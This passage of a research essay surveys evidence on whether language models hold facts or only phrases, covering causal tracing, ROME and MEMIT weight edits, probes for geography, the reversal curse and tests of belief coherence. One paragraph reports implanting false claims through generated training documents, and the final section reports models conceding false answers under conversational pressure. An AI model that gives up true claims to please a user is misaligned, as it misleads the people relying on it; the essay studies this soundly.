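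Two measurements by Geva and colleagues support this account. Attributes that attention ranked first among candidate tokens ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting them and not just copying the leading candidate. When the researchers replaced the subject's hidden states with versions from early layers, before enrichment was complete, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to 50%.

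*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes research that traced enrichment in more detail, using athletes' names. Attention in the first layers gathers the parts of a name at its last token. MLPs then convert the name into a representation of the athlete's sport that later layers can easily read.

These experiments were about other facts, so applying them to Burundi is an extrapolation. Word order might matter. In "LeBron James plays the sport of", the name comes before the relation, so the name's hidden state can't depend on the relation. In Shanahan's sentence, "south" comes before "Rwanda", so the network could start selecting Burundi as soon as it reaches "Rwanda".

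### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Geva and colleagues built on causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find the parts of a network that matter most for recalling a fact. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They first ran it normally and saved all the hidden states. In the second run, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its saved value and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

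They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the last token.

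To test this, they changed a fact directly in the weights. They treated one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. A key, k, is a list of numbers that stands for a subject such as the Space Needle, and the product Wk is the value, which contains what the network recalls about it. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds a new value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" and changes W so that the old key retrieves it. In its simplest form, the edit is:

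W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*, and any key at right angles to k still retrieves its old value. But the edit also changes the values retrieved by keys that overlap with k. If the keys for Rwanda and Kenya both had length 1 and an overlap of 0.6, editing Rwanda's value would shift Kenya's value by 0.6 times as much. ROME's full formula reduces this interference by using statistics about keys from a sample of Wikipedia.

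After these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test of 10,000 facts. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers with the strongest effects in causal tracing weren't reliably the best ones to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer, since a change elsewhere might override it.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) supports the idea that edits override facts without erasing them. The experimenters edited three models with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads changes over several layers, and then added a recovery prefix to the prompt. The original answers regained support at about the same stage of the computation as in the unedited models. With the prefix, the hidden states of the edited and unedited models also pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of about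 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The prefix improves recall in unedited models too, so some of the recovery may not come from reversing the edit.

Edits are also less thorough than you might expect from the 99.8% figure. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they can work on the tested prompt but fail more often on natural questions. It adds that researchers test separately whether edits spread to related facts.

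### Several mechanisms at once

Later research supports the broad outline of enrichment and extraction but finds that the roles of attention and MLPs are less clearly separated. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) repeated causal tracing on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, and found that both attention and MLPs matter for factual recall, mostly in the first five layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) confirmed that information about the subject reaches the last token mainly in later layers, but found that MLPs can help extract the answer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as "distributed but partially localizable", which seems about right.

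*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) shows how several parts of a model can together produce an answer that none of them singles out. Each layer has many attention units, called heads. Some heads raise the scores of words associated with the subject, whether or not those words answer the question. Others raise the scores of words that fit the relation being asked about, without favouring the correct answer.

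Suppose the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Subject heads add 3 to the scores of "basketball" and "Chicago", and relation heads add 3 to the scores of "basketball" and "football" (these figures are invented). "Basketball" then has a score of 6, and the other two have 3 each. If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "basketball" a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + 2e³), or about 0.91. The model can therefore answer correctly without storing the fact that Jordan plays basketball as a single entry.

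Adding up separate associations wouldn't be enough to complete Shanahan's sentence. Rwanda borders Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Heads that favour words associated with Rwanda could raise the scores of all four, and heads that favour countries would raise all four again. To predict Burundi, the network needs something that responds to the combination of "Rwanda" and "south". *Summing Up the Facts* also found mixed heads, which attend to both the subject and the relation and often favour the right answer, so a transformer has parts that could do this.

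### Dallas, Texas, Austin

All this is compatible with a table that stores facts about subjects instead of whole phrases. A harder test is whether a network can combine two of those facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model that had memorised this sentence could answer in one step. Otherwise, it would have to work out, before producing a token, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

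Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to do several unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more interpretable replacement for the network's MLPs, built from features that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect each other and the answer.

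The graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a path to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas", so the model combined facts and used a more direct association at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. To find the features for California, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

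This result is strong evidence that the model did not answer this prompt from a table of memorised phrases, because the text still said "Dallas" and a memorised ending would still have been "Austin". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, contrasts the model with a "regurgitating" one that gives the right answer without connecting Dallas, Texas and Austin.

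One could run the same test on the prompt "The capital of the country to the south of Rwanda is". If the model finds the capital by first identifying Burundi, replacing the features for Burundi with those for Uganda should change its answer from Gitega to Kampala.

It isn't clear how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original network exactly, and nobody can interpret the error terms that make up the difference. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the network selects which earlier tokens to draw on, an important part of recalling a fact. The interventions are better evidence than the graph because they changed the output of the original model.

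### Reading coordinates from hidden states

If a model has an organised picture of the world, it might contain something like a map. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to read a property off the model's hidden states. They run thousands of place names through the model, save the hidden states, and fit weighted sums of those numbers to each place's latitude and longitude. They then test the probe on places that they left out of the fitting. The usual score is:

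R² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information, because hidden states can contain things that have no effect on the output. It also doesn't show that the model has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network could have only a label for each country. A probe could then learn to add −2.0 for the label "Rwanda" and −3.4 for "Burundi", their approximate latitudes. It would correctly place Burundi south of Rwanda, but only the probe would have learned where the countries are, from coordinates the researchers gave it.

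Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) got modest results in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They trained probes on 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, using GPT-2, two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and Word2Vec, a much simpler program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. The probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, and GPT-2 generally did worse than Word2Vec. Kigali and Bujumbura are less than 180 km apart, so errors of this size are too large to establish which is further south.

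Liétard and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell if two countries share a border. It was right 81% of the time with GPT-2 and 85% with Word2Vec. When they shuffled the answers to check whether the classifier could succeed without geographical information, it was right about half the time. They suggest that such information comes from names appearing together in text. Copenhagen and Malmö, for example, both appear in text about the bridge that connects them.

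Gurnee and Tegmark had much better results with larger models. They used the names of 39,585 places around the world and the Llama 2 base models. The R² was 0.91 for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, and a more complicated probe improved it only slightly. But for places within New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

To test whether the model only has country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict where that country's places were. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, which would average 50% for random guesses. In the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when they left the country out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this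 weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features, and say it doesn't rule out labels for groups other than countries.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark wrote in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". In *Muddles about Models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about their results but thought that finding something in a model that correlates with location doesn't show that the model represents location.

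### How much geography comes from word associations

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this objection by running Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on simple word associations. He used programs like Word2Vec, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence, and averaged the numbers for the words in each place's name. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. For example, places further east had numbers closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west had numbers closer to those of the names of American universities.

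Llama did better partly because it could identify which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried using a separate list of numbers for each Wikipedia article, which distinguishes places that share a name. Predictions from these lists had an R² of 0.79. On the same places, the median error was about 760 km for Llama and about 2,450 km for the Wikipedia-based predictions.

Most of Llama's improvement came from getting the country right. Always guessing the average position of a place's country would have scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz trained the probe without one continent, its predictions for places there were worse than guessing the average position of those places, whichever model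 or word list he used.

These results undermine the idea that a high R² shows the model has a map, but they don't show that Llama lacks one. After Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that he could predict from a place's country, a new probe still ordered places within countries fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Most of this correlation remained when he also removed what the simple word lists could predict. The model seems to hold some information about where places are within a country. The largest model he tested was the 7-billion-weight Llama, and he says that stronger models may do better.

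An error of 760 km is still more than four times the distance from Kigali to Bujumbura. The model could place the two cities correctly relative to each other if its errors for nearby places go in the same direction, but the overall score doesn't show whether they do.

### A map of Manhattan

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan had learned its street map. Each ride was a sequence of tokens for the starting point, the destination and the turns, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, the result looked nothing like Manhattan. The model also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the real map.

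This became a well-known example of a model that gives good directions despite having an incoherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's internals and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from rides that had reached it to get a pattern of activity. For 99.6% of the intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. The network also encoded the streets. Given the taxi's hidden state and a legal turn, a probe found the right next intersection 89% of the time, including at intersections left out of the probe's training.

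They then changed the network's internal representation of the taxi's position without changing the input. In each of 200 tests, they subtracted the pattern for the current intersection and added the pattern for another one that was also a single move from the destination. The network chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of the tests. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection. The patterns therefore guide the network's choices as well as matching the streets.

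The network's map is good, but it makes mistakes because it often loses track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so activating one partly activates others. When a ride is already long and the destination is still far away, which was rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%.

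Their result corrects the standard reading for the network trained on random walks but doesn't apply to all the taxi networks. Those trained on shortest routes or noisy shortest routes had much poorer maps, in which the same method could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections. These networks still encoded the direction of the destination, which was apparently enough for many of their predictions. Training on next tokens can therefore produce either a detailed map or a partial substitute for one, depending largely on the data.

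### Relations between places

The Manhattan network shows that predicting tokens can produce internal states that relate to one another as real places do, and that those states can guide what the network does. This counts against the claim that a next-token predictor can only model relations between words. But the network was trained only on routes through one city, with tokens that recorded movements between intersections, whereas a language model has to learn geography from people's descriptions, mixed in with text about everything else.

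Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes some direct evidence from an experiment on geography stored in a language model. Researchers used a probe to find the directions in the model's hidden states that matched latitude and longitude. When the text mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the hidden state further from the value that matched the city's coordinates according to the probe. The model then became much worse at identifying the city's country. Pushing the hidden state towards that value improved its answers slightly.

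This suggests that the model uses the information the probe reads. It doesn't show that the information is a map, because the question was about countries. If the probe mostly picked up country labels, as Barenholtz's results suggest, disrupting them would also make the model name the wrong country.

Other experiments study layouts described in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could tell "above", "below", "left" and "right" apart in 10,000 sentences about pairs of objects. That is weak evidence by itself, because the probes might only be detecting the word "left". *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) gives stronger evidence. Probes trained on simple, controlled descriptions also worked on more natural ones in four languages, and shifting the hidden states along the directions the probes found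 changed the model's predictions. A model can therefore represent a spatial relation in a way that isn't tied to one wording, at least when the text has just stated it.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of supplying locations to models that describe places in cities such as Los Angeles. Probes recovered coordinates at least as well when the models received each location as a continuous numerical encoding as when they saw the coordinates written out beside the descriptions. The paper argues that written coordinates should have done best if the models were only learning which text goes with which coordinates. But written coordinates may have done no better simply because digits are an awkward format for a network to use. The models also received the locations directly, so the result is about how they organise geography they are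 given, not what they had already learned from text.

Language models evidently store more than familiar sentences. They can recall a fact about a subject, combine it with another fact, and change their answer when researchers alter the intermediate step. The Dallas experiment is the best evidence that the model uses a stored relation, because the prompt never mentions Texas. One could still call this a relation between the words "Texas" and "Austin", but some of Claude's features aren't specific to any one language. Anthropic found that the same features for smallness and opposites were active when it asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

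The evidence for a map fine enough to put Burundi south of Rwanda is much weaker. A model could answer correctly without a map if it has stored the fact that Burundi is Rwanda's southern neighbour. Researchers could test for a map by shifting Rwanda's represented position in the network to the south of Burundi, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi. A model with a usable map should then answer that Burundi is to the north, and its answers about routes and distances should change to match.

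## Whether a model can use a fact beyond the sentence that states it

If Alice knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, she can do more than finish that sentence. She can say that Rwanda is north of Burundi, or tell a driver heading south from Kigali which border lies ahead. If she also knows that Uganda is north of Rwanda, she can work out that Burundi is south of Uganda, and if she speaks French, she can say all this in French.

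Researchers can test a model for these abilities without examining its internals. The tests need to rule out the possibility that the model has only stored phrases and their endings.

| Test | Example | What a store of phrases would need to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The country to the south of Rwanda is" | That sentence |
| Rewording | "Whose territory begins where Rwanda's ends in the south?" | A separate entry for each wording |
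| Another language | "Le pays au sud du Rwanda est" | French text that states the fact |
| Reversal | "The country to the north of Burundi is" | A sentence in the opposite order |
| Combination | "Driving south from Kigali, you reach the border with" | Text about that journey |
| Inference | "Is Burundi north or south of Uganda?" | A sentence comparing the two countries |
| Supposition | "If Rwanda and Burundi swapped names, which would Kigali be in?" | Text about an exchange that nobody has proposed |
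| Pressure | "I'm certain it's Tanzania. Don't you agree?" | Dialogues in which people stick to this answer |

A large store of sentences could pass several of these tests for a well-known fact. Encyclopedias describe the border between Rwanda and Burundi in their articles on both countries, so a model that passes the reversal test for that border may have learned both sentences. Stored sentences are less likely to supply the answers to an inference test. Nine sentences about neighbours fix the order of ten countries in a line from north to south, but there are 45 pairs to ask about, and few writers would compare most of them. Experimenters often use obscure or invented facts because they can then be more confident about what the training text did not contain.

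### Filling in blanks

Early research relied mostly on the completion test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues said that a model knows where Dante was born if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". This treats predicting the word as knowing the fact, which Shanahan later objected to.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) used one fill-in-the-blank sentence pattern for each kind of fact and had models rank about 21,000 possible words for the blank. The best model was the larger version of Google's BERT, which fills gaps using the text on both sides. On 34,039 facts of 41 kinds, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but 24.3% on relations like diplomatic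 ties, where each country has many partners.

Some of BERT's mistakes suggest that it was following the pattern of the sentence. For "Hamburg Airport is named after", it ranked "Hess", "Hermann" and "Schmidt" above "Hamburg", although the answer was in the prompt. Petroni and colleagues warned that even its correct answers might come from learning which names occur together. They also called their scores a lower bound on what the models know, because a different wording sometimes got a better answer. But a right answer that depends on a particular wording could equally mean that the model has learned the wording rather than the fact.

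*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model "encodes" a fact and whether it knows it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. In one task, the model received the text of an article up to a missing name, typically about 100 words, and had to supply the name. In another, it received the same text followed by a question. A model encoded the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to either task were right. To count as knowing the fact, it had to pass the same threshold on each of four questions without the article, with two wordings in each direction.

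GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed the stricter test for roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. The best current models can therefore complete the original passage for almost all facts of this kind, but that doesn't guarantee that they can answer questions about those facts.

### Other words and other languages

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Yanai Elazar and colleagues, 2021) tested models of BERT's generation with 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. The models often changed their answers when only the wording changed, and the researchers called the models' consistency poor.

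Current models do much better on average. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions of them. They ran 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant differences. A model that had only stored phrases from Wikipedia should have done better with Wikipedia's wording. A model could still be inconsistent on individual facts, though. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly in each wording, the 20% it gets wrong may not be the same facts both times.

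*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can memorise a question's text without knowing the answer. Three models with 7 billion weights could recite the answer options for 6.5–7% of the questions in the MMLU exam after seeing only the question, but their accuracy on these questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest. The researchers then reduced each question to an entity, an attribute and some context, to remove the familiar wording. They estimated that the open models they tested had mastered 19.0% of the knowledge in MMLU and memorised another 19.6% by rote. These figures are a poor guide to current models, because the tested models were small and old, and because reducing a question in this way can make it harder as well as less familiar.

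Translating a question is a more demanding test than rewording it, because almost none of the original words remain. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, July 2026) tested 30 open models on the same 3,300 quiz questions in six languages. Each question had four options, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. Average accuracy was 0.51 in English and French, 0.47 in Italian, 0.46 in German and Spanish, and 0.45 in Dutch. Random guessing would score 0.25.

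Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 in English, 0.66 in French and 0.58 in each of the other four languages. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 51% of the answers in English and 44% in Dutch. Mosolova and Seddah don't list Dutch among its training languages, although its web text presumably included some. A model that had stored only English phrases would have scored about 0.25 in Dutch by guessing, so Llama must be able to use much of what it learned in more than one language. But it apparently can't retrieve some facts in Dutch that it can retrieve in English.

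Translation can also change how hard a question is, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models or let any model reason before answering. The subject mattered at least as much as the language. All 30 models knew the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four knew what was on the pin that Katniss receives in *The Hunger Games*. Geography was one of the models' stronger subjects, so a question about Rwanda's neighbours would probably have been easier than most.

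### Facts that work in one direction

Models failed most strikingly on the reversal test. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about fictional people. They stated 30 facts with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and 30 with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They gave each fact in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

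| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the order was reversed and the prompt described the director of "A Journey Through Time", the model gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders made no difference. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so the difficulty was in using what training had put into the weights.

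The training penalty helps explain this, because the Barrington sentences train the network to predict the film from the name but not the name from the film. The laws of probability also allow a model to give one statement a high probability and its reverse a low one, since "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" and "The director of…" begin different strings. These probabilities are inconsistent only if one takes both strings to state the same fact.

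For places, a correct reversal has to change the relation as well as the order of the names. Jeon and colleagues define the reverse of a fact as the statement with the inverse relation, so "Burundi is south of Rwanda" becomes "Rwanda is north of Burundi". A model that only swapped the names would produce the false statement "Rwanda is south of Burundi".

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it got only 33% of these pairs right, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which sentences GPT-4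 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports the word-order explanation with a controlled study. It reports that the models did understand inverse relations, and that seeing facts in both orders made their accuracy nearly equal in both directions. But people don't write every fact both ways. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because a few things come up constantly in text and most come up rarely. Many rare facts will therefore appear in only one order. They suggested also training on reversed text, with names kept intact.

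Changing only the training data can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this and raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights on reversals from near zero to 50%. The failure is therefore not an unavoidable result of predicting from left to right.

A model that passes the reversal test might hold two one-way associations instead of one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models trained to fill in hidden words to see which they held. On the invented celebrities, BERT got 86.4% of the reversals right, and Google's Gemma 3 4B got 45.0% after training that combined hidden words with next-token prediction. Both scored zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

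Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and in the Gemma model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the change in internal state between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. They concluded that the models seemed to store each direction as a separate entry. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the models might have connected the two directions nonlinearly. Still, passing a reversal test isn't enough to show that a model has a single record of the border that it can use from either side.

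The gap is much smaller in recent models. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 without reasoning correctly recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one.

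That conclusion seems too strong, because a multiple-choice question contains the answer. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can answer without having to recall his name from hers. It can start from his name, recall his mother's name in the familiar direction and match it to the question.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current systems generate reasoning before they answer. In GPT-5, this reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2. The strongest models failed the full four-question test on 11–12% of the facts with reasoning, compared with about a quarter to a third without it.

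Reasoning can help a model answer a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", even though the question has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two causes. One is additional computation, which the paper tested by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated words contain no information about the answer, so the improvement must have come from the additional computation. A single "Let me think." helped less.

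The other cause was that the model recalled related facts. The researchers extracted these from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining list in the prompt with reasoning turned off. The list alone produced most of the improvement. However, the model was more likely to give a false answer if it had invented facts while reasoning.

For reversal, this seems to work around the problem more than fix it. A model that can't directly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might list some famous actors and recall each one's mother. Once it has written "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the fact is in the text, where even GPT-4 could reverse it. The model's weights haven't changed, so it may have to repeat the search the next time someone asks.

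The same applies to questions that combine several facts. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes models that can handle each part of a problem but can't put the parts together. Combining facts internally is harder for models than writing out the steps, though Claude's internal step from Dallas to Texas shows that a model can sometimes do it. A model that can't combine the facts about Uganda and Burundi internally could first write "Uganda is north of Rwanda" and "Burundi is south of Rwanda", then use those sentences to answer.

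Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one is assessing the bare model or the deployed system. The model's next-token distribution may favour the wrong country straight after the question, while the deployed system answers correctly after writing a few sentences. People also have to work out many things they would normally say they know, such as which month comes four months before March. If Alice pictures a map before answering that Burundi is south of Uganda, it would be odd to deny that she knows it for that reason.

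### Changing one fact and checking the others

Someone who learns that a border has moved will also change their answers about routes and neighbours. Researchers have tested whether models do the same by editing a single fact in their weights. Roi Cohen and colleagues checked about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). In one example, a model that learns Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods did not consistently change related answers. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

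In another 2023 paper, *MQuAKE*, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could state a new fact but often failed on questions that needed it as one step of several. For example, a model edited to say that Rwanda's southern neighbour is Tanzania should also change its answer when asked for the capital of the country south of Rwanda. The researchers got better results by storing the edited facts outside the network and having the model answer one step at a time, checking each step against those facts. This also works around the problem, since the weights still don't contain a usable version of the new fact.

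These failures are limited evidence about facts learned in training, because an edit changes how a network responds to a particular subject, whereas ordinary training exposes it to a fact in many settings. An edit's consequences can also be unclear. If Tanzania were directly south of Rwanda, Burundi might have moved, shrunk or joined Tanzania, and the edit doesn't determine which.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, compared two ways of implanting a false claim in a model, which were editing its weights directly and training it further on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Direct editing didn't implant the claims deeply, but models trained on the documents often used them in related problems and kept to them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile even after this training. The training still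 consisted of predicting text, so the results suggest that the variety of the text strongly affects whether a model can use a fact or only repeat it.

### Sixteen questions about one case

The tests so far check whether answers are right. Smolin and Wilder checked whether a model's answers fit together, even if they were wrong. Their September 2026 paper covers three kinds of uncertain judgment: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result. They took 500 cases of each kind and gave the model 16 prompts about each case. In three of the prompts they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

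They supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. This is the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Each of the 13 decisions has its own constants a and b, which are the same for all the cases, and b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated the constants from some of the cases, then inferred z for a new case from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest.

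Suppose a model's degree of belief that a player is the werewolf is 0.25. It should accept a bet that wins four points if he is and loses one if he isn't, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. It should refuse if the prize is only two points, because it would lose 0.25 points on average. If it refused the first bet and accepted the second, no single degree of belief would be consistent with both choices.

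For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Concordance was much lower for weaker models, which were also more likely to change their decision when the same choice was presented as a bet rather than, for example, a statement of how bad mistakes would be. The presentation made little difference to the strongest models, and their stated probabilities alone gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power.

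Stored phrases explain this result poorly, because no text is likely to pair the details of each case with each of these bets. But a very simple system can also be coherent. A hospital's risk calculator could compute one probability for each patient and compare it with the threshold for each decision. Its answers would be perfectly consistent, although few people would say that it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. Their result matters most to interpretationists, who think that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour.

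The models' beliefs changed substantially during reasoning. In two of the models, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave for a case depended on which reasoning came before the answer. That might be reasonable for a hard medical judgment but would be more worrying for a settled fact. One could adapt the method to geography by asking for probabilities, bets and travel decisions about hundreds of pairs of countries.

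### Beliefs under pressure

A model can give coherent answers to separate questions and still abandon them in an argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that 2+2=4, that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon and that evolution is true. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Their script had 20 turns of pressure and no evidence against the claim itself. Some turns appealed to friendship and trust, and others argued that a model can't really know anything because it only has its training data.

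All the models gave in at some point. Some of the older ones agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user said that friends should trust each other. Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave in to sceptical arguments about whether they could know anything.

The scoring may make the models look less stable than they are. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. With 20 turns and five runs, a model has 100 chances to fail on each claim. If it failed at random 1% of the time, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The turns aren't independent, because earlier concessions stay in the conversation, but a single lapse is still weak evidence of how often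 a model gives way.

Sokol and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion, that the models didn't reliably protect these claims. They didn't test people with the same script, and they note that a model might be going along with the user without saying so. If Bob said "Fine, it's Tanzania" to end an argument, Alice wouldn't conclude that he had never known the answer. She would learn more by asking him for directions afterwards, because if he still sent her towards Burundi, he had only changed what he said.

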